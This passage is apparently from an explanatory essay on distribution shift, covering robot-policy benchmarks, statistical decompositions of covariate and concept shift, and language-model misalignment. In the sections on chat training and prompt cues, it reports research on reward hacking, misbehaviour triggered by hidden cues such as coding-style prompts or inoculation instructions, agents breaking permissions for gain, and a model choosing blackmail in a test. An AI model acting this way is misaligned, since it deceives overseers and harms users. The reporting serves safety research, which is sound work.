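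The wrist camera helps because it moves with the arm, so its view stays similar to the training images when the main camera moves. Three models with a wrist camera still succeeded in 43% to 67% of runs when the main camera's image was blacked out, but almost never when both images were.

Fei and colleagues also tested OpenVLA-OFT under two changes at once, with 2,000 runs for each combination. Two changes that separately leave 80% and 70% of the normal success rate would together leave 56% if their effects were independent. The pairs consistently left less than this calculation predicts, so testing one change at a time understates the loss when several things change together.

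### Which cues do the policies follow?

OpenVLA-OFT's success fell by only 16 points when Fei and colleagues reworded the instruction, but two further tests suggest that the drop was small because the model often ignores the instruction. When they gave it no instruction at all, its success barely changed on the suite of tasks that vary the object, and fell substantially only on long tasks. They also named a different target in the same scene, such as tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup, and changed the success check to match. Success fell almost to zero, because the models tended to carry out the original task.

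Zhou and colleagues found similar behaviour. When they removed a bottle of salad dressing from the scene, the arm still reached for its usual place. When they replaced the instruction with random letters, the arm made almost the same movements as before. These were individual demonstrations, but the researchers also measured success rates. On the suite of tasks that vary the goal, moving the objects reduced the success rate of OpenVLA and π0 to 0%, while the newer π0.5 still succeeded in 38% of runs. In a separate test, OpenVLA and π0 failed completely once the object was more than 0.2 units from its usual position, and π0.5 did so beyond about 0.4 units.

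If a scene nearly always comes with the same task in training, a policy can identify the task from the picture alone. The rules "follow the instruction" and "do what is usual in this scene" then fit the training data about equally well, just as "treat the younger" and "treat the walk-ins" both fit the clinic's records.

The instruction still affects some of these policies. In *LIBERO-MOR*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) added a single distracting clause to otherwise intact instructions, and OpenVLA-OFT kept only 0.5% of its normal success. It kept about two-thirds when they paraphrased the instruction, added typing errors or made it vague. A policy that ignored the words could not fail in this way. The two results suggest that OpenVLA-OFT can often do without an instruction, but that certain kinds of wording disrupt it.

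### Results from 2026

Newer policies lose less, but a gap remains. In *RoboSeed*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a policy called ABot-M0 on standard LIBERO demonstrations. It succeeded in 96.75% of 2,000 standard runs and, without further training, in 80.03% of the 10,030 altered tasks in the LIBERO-Plus benchmark. It therefore failed about six times as often on the altered tasks.

*MachEmbodied-U0* (2026) reports a similar gap, with one model scoring 99.0% on the standard tasks and 82.5% on the altered ones. Two other new systems, described in *ΔWAM* (2026) and *Leap-VLA* (2026), have quite different strengths. The next table gives their LIBERO-Plus success rates in percent.

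| Policy | All changes | Camera | Starting pose | Lighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 69.6 | 56.4 | 31.9 | 88.7 |
| ABot-M0 | 80.0 | 65.7 | 60.8 | 94.9 |
| MachEmbodied-U0 | 82.5 | 70.2 | 75.7 | 97.6 |
| ΔWAM | 87.8 | 60.9 | 96.2 | 86.8 |
| Leap-VLA | 69.2 | 77.2 | 68.4 | 53.5 |

OpenVLA-OFT and Leap-VLA have almost the same overall score, but which is better depends on the target context. OpenVLA-OFT would be ahead by 35 points if only the lighting changed, while Leap-VLA would be ahead by 21 points if only the camera moved.

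Training on altered scenes can remove much of the loss. Fei and colleagues trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 additional successful runs with the same kinds of changes as the test. Its success rate rose from 55.6% to 92.8% with a moved camera, but only from 21.7% to 30.3% with a new starting pose. *ZimaBlue* (2026) reports a similar improvement for moved cameras, from 58.1% to 95.4%.

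These results also help separate regret from a fall in the best achievable value. A policy can succeed more than 90% of the time from the new viewpoints, so the tasks themselves have not become much harder, and most of the original loss was regret. The same is true of new starting poses, where ΔWAM succeeds 96% of the time. But the additional training data contained the kinds of changes used in the test, so the results do not show how well the policies would perform under other kinds.

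Chen and colleagues tested a wider range of problems. They ran seven policies under 22 kinds of change, each at three strengths, for 93,800 runs in total, including the unaltered ones. Success rates ranged from 79% to 97% in unaltered runs and from 40% to 63% in altered ones. GR00T-N1.7 and AVA-VLA both scored 95.0% without changes, but with them GR00T-N1.7 scored 57.4% and AVA-VLA scored 49.7%.

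Covering part of the image did the most harm, leaving models with an average of 33% of their normal success rate. Adding irrelevant objects did the least harm, leaving them with 78%. Results varied widely between models. Under the strongest motion blur, π0.5 kept only 0.5% of its normal success rate, while TBD-VLA kept about 68%.

### Which robot results are comparable?

The LIBERO-Plus paper reports results from an initial experiment with ten models and from a final benchmark, for which Fei and colleagues filtered and rebalanced the tasks. With a moved camera, OpenVLA-OFT scores 59.7% in the initial experiment and 56.4% on the final benchmark. The ABot-M0 result belongs with the final benchmark results, and its total is 80.03%, compared with 69.6% for OpenVLA-OFT.

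With 10,030 tasks, sampling error is less than half a point, so the larger differences between policies are real for the versions tested. The policies also differ in size, earlier training data and fine-tuning, so their scores do not show which design is best. Ma and colleagues trained each policy only once, and another training run might give a somewhat different score.

Fei and colleagues assigned the benchmark's five difficulty levels according to how well four models did on each task, so the levels do not measure distance either. Leap-VLA's success rate falls from 80.4% at the easiest level to 53.3% at the hardest, so tasks that were hard for those four models are also hard for a newer one. This drop does not tell us how success declines as the camera moves further away.

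Scores from different benchmarks are not comparable. *ΔWAM* reports a score of 85.7% for the π0.5 model on LIBERO-Plus, but the model scores 62.7% on LIBERO-MOR and 38% in the LIBERO-PRO test with moved objects. Even without changes to the test conditions, Fei and colleagues report 95.2% for UniVLA, while Chen and colleagues report 79.0%. Chen and colleagues limited all runs to 220 steps, which may explain part of the difference.

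An overall score also depends on how many changes of each kind a benchmark includes. Ten of the 22 changes in LIBERO-MOR affect vision and only two affect the surroundings, so a robot whose camera works well but whose commands often arrive late would need an average that weights the changes differently. All these tests took place in simulation, so they don't measure how much performance a real robot would lose.

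### Which robot tests change only the inputs?

Moving the camera, changing the lighting or starting the arm in a new pose is covariate shift, because the goal and the physics stay the same. Many of the new images have no close match in the training data, so these tests are more like the clinic with no older patients in its source data than the one where older patients are rare.

Naming a new target changes the right action, but this can still be covariate shift because the instruction is part of the context, just as a patient's age is when an older patient needs a different treatment from a younger one. It would be concept shift if the same instruction in the same scene now required a different action. Zhou and colleagues' formula for one of their changes does keep the instruction fixed while changing the goal, although their description suggests that the instruction changes too.

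Several of the changes in LIBERO-MOR alter what an action does, so they are not covariate shift. These include delayed, noisy or dropped commands and changes in an object's weight or friction. Excluding them would make the average loss slightly larger, because the policies kept 61% of their normal success when the commands changed and 74% when the surroundings changed, but 54% to 56% when the images, instructions or readings of the arm's position changed.

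False position readings are a less obvious exception. If a sensor places the gripper three centimetres from its true position, the policy's input looks ordinary, but its relation to the reward has changed, so the right movement for that reading is no longer what it was in training. An instruction that no longer specifies which bowl to pick up creates a similar problem, because the information that determines the right action has become hidden context. Even a perfect policy with the same inputs might fail in these tests, so part of the measured loss may not be regret.

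### Does chat training carry over to agents?

A language model is also a policy, with the prompt as its context and the response as its action. Developers train it to behave well on some kinds of prompts, but users may send other kinds.

MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), in *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*, studied models that had learned to earn rewards by exploiting flaws in how their tasks were graded. According to *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), this training also led to misaligned behaviour more generally. MacDiarmid and colleagues then gave the models standard safety training, which used human feedback on chat-like prompts. The misaligned behaviour disappeared in chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained in some tests of agentic tasks, where a model acts through software tools over several steps.

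Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, argue that we should expect such gaps. Most safety tests give a model a short description of a situation and often a few possible answers, whereas an agent has to find the relevant facts among emails, files and messages, and can combine many small actions into a plan. An agent also gets feedback from its environment, and the software it runs in may add memory and planning steps. They cite experiments in which models usually refused harmful requests in chat but often carried them out as agents. They consider this evidence preliminary because nobody knows how large the difference generally is.

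An agent can behave badly in a new context because its training was flawed, rather than because good training failed to carry over. When Anthropic investigated why its Claude 4 model chose blackmail in a test scenario, one of its initial hypotheses was that the behavioural training had unintentionally encouraged this behaviour. If so, the new context would only have revealed the flaw.

Safety training can also carry over in part. *Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026) compares two policies trained on only one type of task, one of which also received safety feedback. On that type of task, the policy with safety feedback committed no violations in 48 attempts. On a different type of task, the policy without safety feedback broke its permissions for gain in 45.2% of 62 runs, and the policy with it did so in 27.4%.

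### Misbehaviour that depends on cues in the prompt

Dubiński and colleagues studied emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it misbehave much more widely. For example, models that learn to write insecure code may also give dangerous medical advice or praise Nazis. One proposed remedy is to mix the insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations.

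The remedy appeared to work on the standard test of eight open-ended questions. With up to 90% insecure code in the mixture, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time, and GPT-4.1 no more than 2.1%. The researchers then asked the same questions with an instruction to format the answer as a Python string. With only 20% insecure code in the mixture, misaligned answers rose to 22.3% for GPT-4o and 31.2% for GPT-4.1.

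A test with few coding-like prompts would hardly detect this misbehavior. If GPT-4o misbehaved on 22.3% of coding-like prompts and never on ordinary ones, a test with 1% coding-like prompts would find a rate of about 0.2%. The rate would be 11% for users whose prompts were half coding-like, just as wrong treatments become more common when more of the patients are older.

Subtler cues can have a similar effect. In another experiment, 20% of the training data was poisonous fish recipes and the rest was harmless recipes without fish. After this training, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time to a message about being bored on a fishing trip, but never when the message mentioned a road trip instead.

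A developer can also train on the helpful conversations after the insecure code instead of mixing the two. In one experiment, training GPT-4o on 10,000 such conversations removed almost all of the misbehavior. The model still misbehaved about ten times as often on coding-like prompts as on ordinary ones, but the rate on coding-like prompts was only 0.41%.

A third remedy, inoculation prompting, adds an instruction during training that presents the bad behaviour as something the user wants. MacDiarmid and colleagues found that it reduced misalignment by 75% to 90%, but Dubiński and colleagues found that the instruction can become a trigger for the behaviour. They trained GPT-4.1 on answers that matched Hitler's biography, with an instruction to adopt unexpected characters when role-playing. The models nearly always called themselves Hitler when given that instruction and almost never did without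 it. Some also called themselves Hitler when told never to adopt unexpected characters.

This weakness was smaller when training conditions were closer to those of MacDiarmid and colleagues. In tests with deliberately wrong trivia answers, where the test prompt included the training instruction, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers to 21.6% of questions after training on another model's responses and to 11.6% after training on its own. Including written reasoning in the training data also reduced the rate, from 18.4% to 3.1% for DeepSeek-V3.1.

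### Can distance predict how far misbehaviour spreads?

In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested whether misbehaviour is worse on prompts that resemble the fine-tuning data. They fine-tuned several models on insecure code or on harmful advice about medicine, money or sport, in 12 combinations of model and data. Before fine-tuning, they ran each model on the training prompts and averaged its activations, the numbers a network computes internally as it processes text. They measured a test prompt's distance from the training prompts as one minus the cosine of the angle between its activations and this average.

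Another language model scored the fine-tuned model's answers to 822 test prompts from 0 to 100 for harmfulness. The average rank correlation between a prompt's distance from the training data and the harmfulness of its answer was −0.73, compared with −0.07 before fine-tuning. Prompts closer to the training data tended to receive more harmful answers because that data taught harmful behaviour, whereas in most examples of covariate shift, it helps to be close to the source data.

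The correlation probably overstates how well distance predicts the answer to any one prompt. The researchers averaged the scores within groups of up to 20 prompts at similar distances, which removes much of the variation between individual prompts. They also report the result from the best network layer for each model, although many other layers showed the same pattern. For the three kinds of harmful advice, closer prompts also tended to be more open-ended, which may have left more room for a harmful answer. This was not a problem for insecure code.

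Distance no longer predicted how harmful the answers were when Li, Dai and colleagues paraphrased a question or added random text fragments to the end. These changes barely altered the question's meaning but could greatly change the harmfulness of the answers, and the correlations between harmfulness and distance were only −0.23 to +0.07. A direction in activation space they fitted to the harmfulness scores correlated more strongly with them, at 0.33 to 0.75. But fitting it requires answers from the fine-tuned model, so a developer cannot use it to predict the effects of fine-tuning in advance.

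Training on the same harmful content caused only about half as much misbehaviour on the standard questions when it was written as code instead of advice. This fits the explanation based on distance, since those questions look more like requests for advice than for code.

### When good answers carry over to the wrong context

A language model can give misaligned answers in new contexts even when its training data contain no bad behaviour. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four models on answers that were appropriate in their own context. One set of 1,000 questions and answers recommended choosing farm animals by sex, another recommended keeping and sharing research data, and a third described dangerous acts such as animals jumping from cliffs. For each set, the researchers then asked 1,000 similarly worded questions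 about situations where the same behaviour would be wrong, such as hiring people or handling app users' data. The table shows the lowest and highest rates of misaligned answers among the four models.

| Test questions | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Gender equality | 0.6% to 3.4% | 29.2% to 51.1% |
| Privacy | 0.2% to 2.4% | 11.9% to 31.2% |
| Physical safety | 6.3% to 25.8% | 17.0% to 31.4% |

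General safety tests barely detected the change, because the models mostly misbehaved on questions related to their own training set. Similar wording was only part of the cause, since paraphrasing the questions reduced the effect but did not remove it.

These rates do not show how common the problem is in practice, because the researchers used a language model to write each test question as a counterpart to a training example and then to make the questions more challenging. They also found a smaller natural case in Dolly, a popular training data set. Fine-tuning on 391 examples that involved choosing between options made models less fair towards groups of people than fine-tuning on 391 random examples.

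Adding general safety examples did not reliably help with the privacy questions, even when they outnumbered the original training examples four to one. Adding only 50 good answers to privacy questions brought the rate back to its level before fine-tuning. We would expect this if the training data lacked the relevant context. But to use this fix, a developer has to know which context is missing.

### Are the language-model cases covariate shift?

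Calling these results covariate shift is an interpretation, and it fits some comparisons better than others. It fits best when we compare a finished model's behavior on a safety test with its behavior in use, treating the test as the source and users' prompts as the target. Dubiński and colleagues, for example, gave the same model ordinary and coding-like prompts and judged its answers by the same standard, so only the inputs differed.

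It fits less well if the fine-tuning data are the source context. Fine-tuning rewards the model for writing insecure code, whereas the later test counts harmful answers as failures, so the standard for a good answer has changed along with the prompts.

Bakman and colleagues' fine-tuning data avoid this problem because the answers in them were good by the same standard that the test used. Questions about hiring and cattle breeding have different right answers, but those answers did not change between training and testing. This resembles a clinic that has only seen younger patients and then treats older ones the same way. But the models usually answered the hiring questions well before fine-tuning, so they had already learned the right behaviour and then partly lost it, which a simple comparison of source and target contexts does not capture.

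Moving from chat to agentic tasks changes the consequences of a model's outputs as well as its inputs. An agent can delete a file by writing a command that a chat model could only show to the user. We could still call this covariate shift if we counted the available tools as part of the context. But then the chat-only training data would contain no agentic contexts, so reweighting those data could not show how the model will behave as an agent.

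## How can one tell whether only the inputs have moved?

Whether only the inputs appear to have moved depends on what the records contain. At the two-group clinic, the value of "treat everyone" falls from 1.7 to −0.4. This fall is due to covariate shift if the clinic records age, but it looks like pure concept shift if the clinic records nothing about its patients.

Most records fall somewhere in between. Suppose the clinic does not record age but does record whether patients are retired. Among older patients, 90% are retired, compared with 10% of younger patients. Retired patients therefore make up 18% of the source and 74% of the target. Half of the retired patients in the source are older, so the average effect of treatment on retired patients is 0.5. In the target, 97% of retired patients are older, and the average effect is −0.92. Among patients who still work, the average effect falls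 from 1.96 in the source to 1.08 in the target. This clinic would see both covariate shift and concept shift, although only the mix of ages has changed.

The general rule follows from splitting the context into a recorded part x and an unrecorded part u:

p(r|x, a) = Σ_u p(u|x, a) p(r|x, u, a).

If u affects the reward, a change in p(u|x, a) generally changes the left-hand side, even when the last factor is the same in both populations. A change in doctors' habits can also change p(u|x, a). If doctors start to treat frail patients they used to leave untreated, and do not record frailty, treated patients of a given age will do worse even though the drug and the patient population are the same.

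*When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal et al., 2025) argues that observed shifts usually result from a change in a hidden variable. If the variable affects the outcome only through the inputs, the result is covariate shift. If it affects both the inputs and the outcome directly, covariate, label and concept shift can all occur at once. Pooled data can then give the wrong direction for an effect. For example, an extra 10 mg of a drug might always raise a patient's score by 1 point at each of three hospitals, but hospitals with sicker patients give higher doses. If the mean doses are 10, 20 and 30 mg and the mean scores are 8, 6 and 4, a regression on the pooled records will make the drug look harmful, provided doses vary little within each hospital.

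*On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) reports on a model trained on Californian census records to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. The model was right for 81.7% of Californians but only 71.4% of Puerto Ricans, a drop of 10.3 points that the paper attributes mostly to concept shift. Adding a variable for how well a person speaks English shrank the drop to 2.1 points. It raised accuracy in California by only 0.1 points, so testing the model there alone would not have shown that the variable mattered.

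### Dividing a fall in performance

An analyst who has some target outcomes can divide a fall in performance into two parts by reweighting the source records to match the target's inputs, as in the earlier section on correcting source data. The change in performance after reweighting is due to the inputs, and the rest of the fall is due to concept shift. For the clinic that records retirement, the reweighted value of "treat everyone" is 0.74 × 0.5 + 0.26 × 1.96 = 0.88. The inputs therefore account for 0.82 of the total fall of 2.1, and concept shift accounts for the other 1.28, or 61%.

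The result depends on the order of the steps. If the analyst instead starts by giving source patients the target's treatment effects, the value drops from 1.7 to 0.72, and concept shift accounts for only 47% of the total fall.

DISDE, a method by Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, compares the two populations' outcomes on a shared distribution of contexts. The density of this distribution is proportional to P(x)Q(x)/(P(x) + Q(x)), which treats the populations alike and is high only where both have plenty of data. The difference in outcomes on the shared distribution is the concept shift. The rest of the difference between source and target outcomes comes from two changes in the inputs, from source to shared and from shared to target.

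The table gives the share of the clinic's fall that each calculation attributes to concept shift.

| What the clinic records | Inputs changed first | Effects changed first | Average of both orders | Shared distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Retirement | 61% | 47% | 54% | 53% |
| Age | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The choice of method matters much less here than the choice of what to record.

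Errors in the weights also end up in the remainder. If the clinic records age but clips its weights at 3, the reweighted value of "treat everyone" is 0.2 instead of −0.4. The analyst would then attribute 0.6 of the fall, or 29%, to a concept shift that never happened.

Real concept shift can also go undetected where the source has little data. Suppose the treatment's effect on older patients changes from −1 in the source to +0.5 in the target, which reverses the right action. With trials of 1,000 patients in each context and the same noise as before, the estimated effect on older patients has a standard error of 1.0 in the source and 0.35 in the target. A standard test at the 5% level would detect the change only about 29% of the time. More target outcomes would help little, because most of the uncertainty comes from the source, which has only 100 older patients.

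### Sharing the change among several causes

Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Why did the Model Fail?*, extend the average over orders to any number of causes. They start from a causal graph, which lists the direct causes of each variable. The graph breaks the joint distribution into separate mechanisms, such as the distribution of age and the distribution of vital signs given age. The method then has three steps:

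1. For every subset of the mechanisms, it switches those in the subset to their target versions and leaves the rest as they were in the source.
2. It estimates the model's performance under each combination by reweighting source records.
3. It credits each mechanism with the average change it causes when it switches, over all the orders in which the mechanisms could switch.

This average is the Shapley value, which game theorists use to divide a joint gain among players. The credits add up to the total change, and a mechanism that has not changed gets no credit.

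Zhang and colleagues work out the formula for a simple simulation. The input X has mean μ₁ in the source and μ₂ in the target, with standard deviation σ in both. The outcome is θ₁X plus noise in the source and θ₂X plus noise in the target, while the model always predicts φX. The rise in squared error divides into

inputs: ½(μ₂² − μ₁²)[(θ₂ − φ)² + (θ₁ − φ)²]

concept: (σ² + ½μ₁² + ½μ₂²)[(θ₂ − φ)² − (θ₁ − φ)²].

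Suppose a model is exactly right in the source, with φ = θ₁ = 1, and that θ₂ = 1.5, μ₁ = 0, μ₂ = 2 and σ = 1. The error rises by 1.25, of which the method attributes 0.5 (40%) to the inputs and 0.75 to concept shift. If only the inputs had moved, the error would not have risen. The method still attributes part of the rise to the inputs because they moved to larger values of X, where the wrong slope produces larger errors.

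Zhang and colleagues regard this as an advantage, since the two shifts compound each other. The credit for concept shift is more useful for judging whether covariate shift alone explains a failure, because it is zero when θ₂ = θ₁. A nonzero credit therefore means that the concept has shifted too, but a concept shift can also leave the credit at zero. If the slope changed from 0.5 to 1.5 and the model predicted X, for example, the squared error would be the same before and after, so the credit would be zero despite a large concept shift.

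An earlier method by Budhathoki and colleagues measures how far each distribution has moved and ignores the model. In the example with φ = 1 and noise of standard deviation 1, it gives 2.0 for the inputs and about 0.6 for the concept, even though the change in the concept matters more for the model's error.

The causal graph has to come from outside the data. Zhang and colleagues describe two processes, one in which X causes Y and one in which Y causes X, where a change in the mean of the cause raises the model's error by the same amount. The first is covariate shift and the second is label shift, so the analyst has to know which process is at work to attribute the error correctly. For a policy, the reward comes after the context, so the causal direction is usually clear. But a hidden disease can cause both the symptoms a doctor records and the response to treatment.

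Zhang and colleagues tested the method on a case much like the running example. They trained a model to predict deaths in intensive care at four hospitals in the American Midwest, removed many of the older patients from the training data, and applied the model to four hospitals in the South. They used only 250 target patients. The Brier score (the mean squared error of the predicted probabilities) rose by 0.0366, and the method attributed 0.0108 of this, or 29.5%, to age. Retraining with more older patients from the Midwest reduced the gap by 36.6%, and worked better than adding the 250 southern patients to the training data. The test confirms that the method can find a shift the researchers planted. It is weaker evidence about the other 70% of the gap, because nobody knows the true causes of that part.

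### How often does concept shift dominate?

Models trained on tabular data, such as census or hospital records, often lose much of their accuracy on new populations. Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2023), in *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*, assembled 15 prediction tasks and measured how much accuracy a well-tuned standard model lost in new groups. The loss ranged from 1.25 percentage points for predicting income in a new region to 34.5 for predicting whether students at new schools would answer their next question correctly.

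These figures do not show how common harmful shifts are, because Gardner and colleagues kept only tasks with a statistically significant gap. The figures also do not show which kind of shift was responsible. Gardner and colleagues expect nearly all real cases to be an unknown mixture, and they mostly leave separating the kinds to others. They find that source accuracy and the change in outcome rates together explain 99% of the variation in target accuracy, but outcome rates can change under every kind of shift. At the clinic that records age, for example, the share of patients who benefit from treatment falls from 90% to 20% without any concept shift.

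Liu, Wang and colleagues tried to separate changes in the inputs from changes in how outcomes depend on them. They applied DISDE to data on income, health coverage, residential mobility, taxi trips and traffic accidents, mostly across American states. The next table gives their main examples.

| Data | Source and target | Drop in accuracy (points) | Share due to concept shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi trips | New York to Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% |
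| Income | California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% |
| Residential mobility | Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% |
| Public health coverage | Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% |
| Traffic accidents | California to Oregon | 21.6 | 60% |
| Public health coverage | 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 13% |
| Income | Younger to older Californians | 11.2 | 0% |

The last row is a useful check on the method because the researchers created this shift themselves. They drew 80% of the source from people of about 25 or younger and reversed the proportions in the target. Only the age mix should have changed, and DISDE found no concept shift. The 11-point drop also shows that covariate shift alone can lower performance as much as a move from California to Puerto Rico.

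The paper reports that concept shift accounted for over half of the drop in 87.2% of 169 source-target pairs with drops of more than 8 points. Its introduction says concept shift was the main cause in 80% of pairs, and the paper does not explain the difference. Elsewhere, it gives 169 as the number of all possible pairs in the seven settings, regardless of drop, so it is unclear exactly which pairs these percentages cover.

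Either figure would make concept shift the usual cause of large drops in these data, but neither figure transfers easily to other settings. Many of the pairs come from the same few census tasks, so the 169 pairs are far from independent tests. The shares also depend on which variables the census records, as the English-language variable showed. Liu, Wang and colleagues suspect that missing variables mainly explain the result. They expect less concept shift in images and text, where the input usually contains most of what determines the label. This fits Zhang and colleagues' analysis of tumour detectors moved between five hospitals, which attributed most of the lost accuracy to changes in the images.

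Later work mostly supports the explanation without repeating the count. Reddy and colleagues report that hidden confounding is widespread in tabular benchmarks. They use this to explain why Nastl and Hardt had found, across 16 data sets, that models given every variable did better in new populations than models given only the likely causes of the outcome. A variable with no causal effect can still carry information about a hidden variable, as retirement does about age.

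In *Explaining Concept Shift with Interpretable Feature Attribution*, Lyu, Turcan and Wilder (2026) accept the earlier result and ask which variables are responsible. Their method keeps the source model fixed and uses target outcomes to fit a correction with as few variables as possible. The number of target records needed grows with the number of variables in the correction, but only with the logarithm of the number of candidate variables. Using records of COVID-19 patients, they found that respiratory failure became a weaker predictor of hospitalisation after the Omicron variant appeared, which agrees with the medical literature.

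A correction of this kind can make errors in a poor source model look like concept shift. Model B from the earlier example predicts an effect of +0.25 for older patients, when the true effect is −1 in both the source and target populations. A correction fitted to target outcomes would be −1.25 for older patients, as if the treatment had become worse for them. Lyu and colleagues therefore offer a second version that fits one correction to both populations and another to the target alone. Since model B has the same error in both populations, the shared correction can account for it.

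These studies test models that predict outcomes, so they don't measure whether the oracle policy has changed, which matters most for a learned policy. A concept shift can make a prediction model much less accurate without changing the oracle policy, as long as no treatment effect changes sign.

### Contexts that only one population has

All these comparisons require contexts that occur in both populations. If the source clinic has no older patients, the source distribution does not define a treatment effect for them. Chen and Xia prove that the usual measure of concept shift, the average difference between source and target outcomes over target contexts, can then take arbitrary values. If older patients make up 80% of the target population and the true effect of treatment on them is −1, the average difference in treatment effects is 0 when we assign the source an effect of −1 for older patients,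 and 2.4 when we assign it +2.

DISDE avoids the problem by convention. Its shared distribution excludes contexts that only one population has, so it counts any loss on them as input shift. For the clinic with no older source patients, it would attribute the whole fall in the value of "treat everyone", from 2.0 to −0.4, to the inputs, even if the target clinic were using a different drug for its older patients.

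Chen and Xia's transport method, described in the section on distances, instead compares outcomes within pairs of nearby contexts. Their concept shift is

the average over pairs (x_S, x_T) of W₁(p_S(y|x_S), p_T(y|x_T)),

where W₁ is the Wasserstein distance between the two outcome distributions. With the penalty that makes the pairing unique, this always has a definite value. If the inputs have the same distribution in both populations and the penalty is zero, it reduces to the usual definition.

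The measure counts some covariate shift as concept shift, and it can also fall when concept shift occurs. Suppose all source patients are 60, all target patients are 70, and the treatment's effect falls steadily from +2 at age 40 to −1 at age 75. The effects at 60 and 70 are about +0.29 and −0.57, so the measure gives a concept shift of 0.86, although the effect at each age is the same in both places. If a new standard of care then halves every effect in the target, concept shift has occurred, but the measure falls to 0.57 because the halved effect at 70, about −0.29, is closer to the source effect at 60.

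### Without target outcomes

A clinic that has not yet treated anyone has only its patients' contexts, which cannot reveal a concept shift. *Explanation Shift* (2023) concludes that monitoring inputs and predictions is not enough to detect a change in a model's performance, and cites several impossibility theorems to the same effect. The clinic can, however, work out how large a concept shift would have to be to change its decision.

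Liu and colleagues propose such a sensitivity analysis in their paper on adapting policies. They assume that the average outcome in each target context is some function of the average outcome in the same source context, with one function ψ₁ for treated patients and another, ψ₀, for untreated ones. The target value of a policy π that treats with probability π(x) is then the average over target contexts of

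π(x) ψ₁(m(x, 1)) + (1 − π(x)) ψ₀(m(x, 0)),

where m(x, 1) and m(x, 0) are the average source outcomes with and without treatment. Nobody knows the two functions, so the analyst tries a range of them and sees when the best policy changes. The paper suggests simple multipliers, ψ₁(u) = ε₁u and ψ₀(u) = ε₀u.

Applying this to the clinic requires outcome scores as well as effects. Suppose younger patients score 12 with treatment and 10 without, and older patients score 5 with treatment and 6 without. Treating younger patients is right as long as 12ε₁ is more than 10ε₀, and leaving older ones untreated is right as long as 5ε₁ is less than 6ε₀. "Treat the younger only" is therefore the best policy when ε₁/ε₀ is between 0.83 and 1.2. If the clinic must treat everyone alike, a smaller departure from 1 can change the best policy. Its target patients would average 6.4 with treatment and 6.8 without,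 so "treat nobody" becomes the wrong choice once ε₁/ε₀ exceeds about 1.06.

In the paper's experiment, the two multipliers are lowered from 1 to 0.1, apparently while being kept equal, and the doubly robust method still does better than the methods it is compared with. Equal multipliers never change the sign of a treatment effect, so the oracle policy stays the same throughout. The clinic's calculation shows that the danger comes from unequal multipliers.

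The safe range for the multipliers also depends on where the outcome scale starts. Adding 90 points to every score leaves the treatment effects unchanged but shrinks the safe range for ε₁/ε₀ from 0.83–1.2 to about 0.98–1.01. Additive shifts, which the framework also allows, avoid this problem. With additive shifts, "treat the younger only" remains best unless the effect on younger patients falls by more than 2 points or the effect on older patients rises by more than 1. With 80% older patients, "treat nobody" remains the better uniform rule unless the average effect rises by more than 0.4.

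Doctors can compare these thresholds with what they know about the two clinics. For example, if half of the older source patients were frail and treatment did nothing for them, the average effect of −1 would mean a loss of 2 for each robust patient. If every older patient in the target were frail, the average effect on that group would rise by 1 point, to zero. The analysis cannot cover contexts missing from the source, because they have no source outcomes to adjust.
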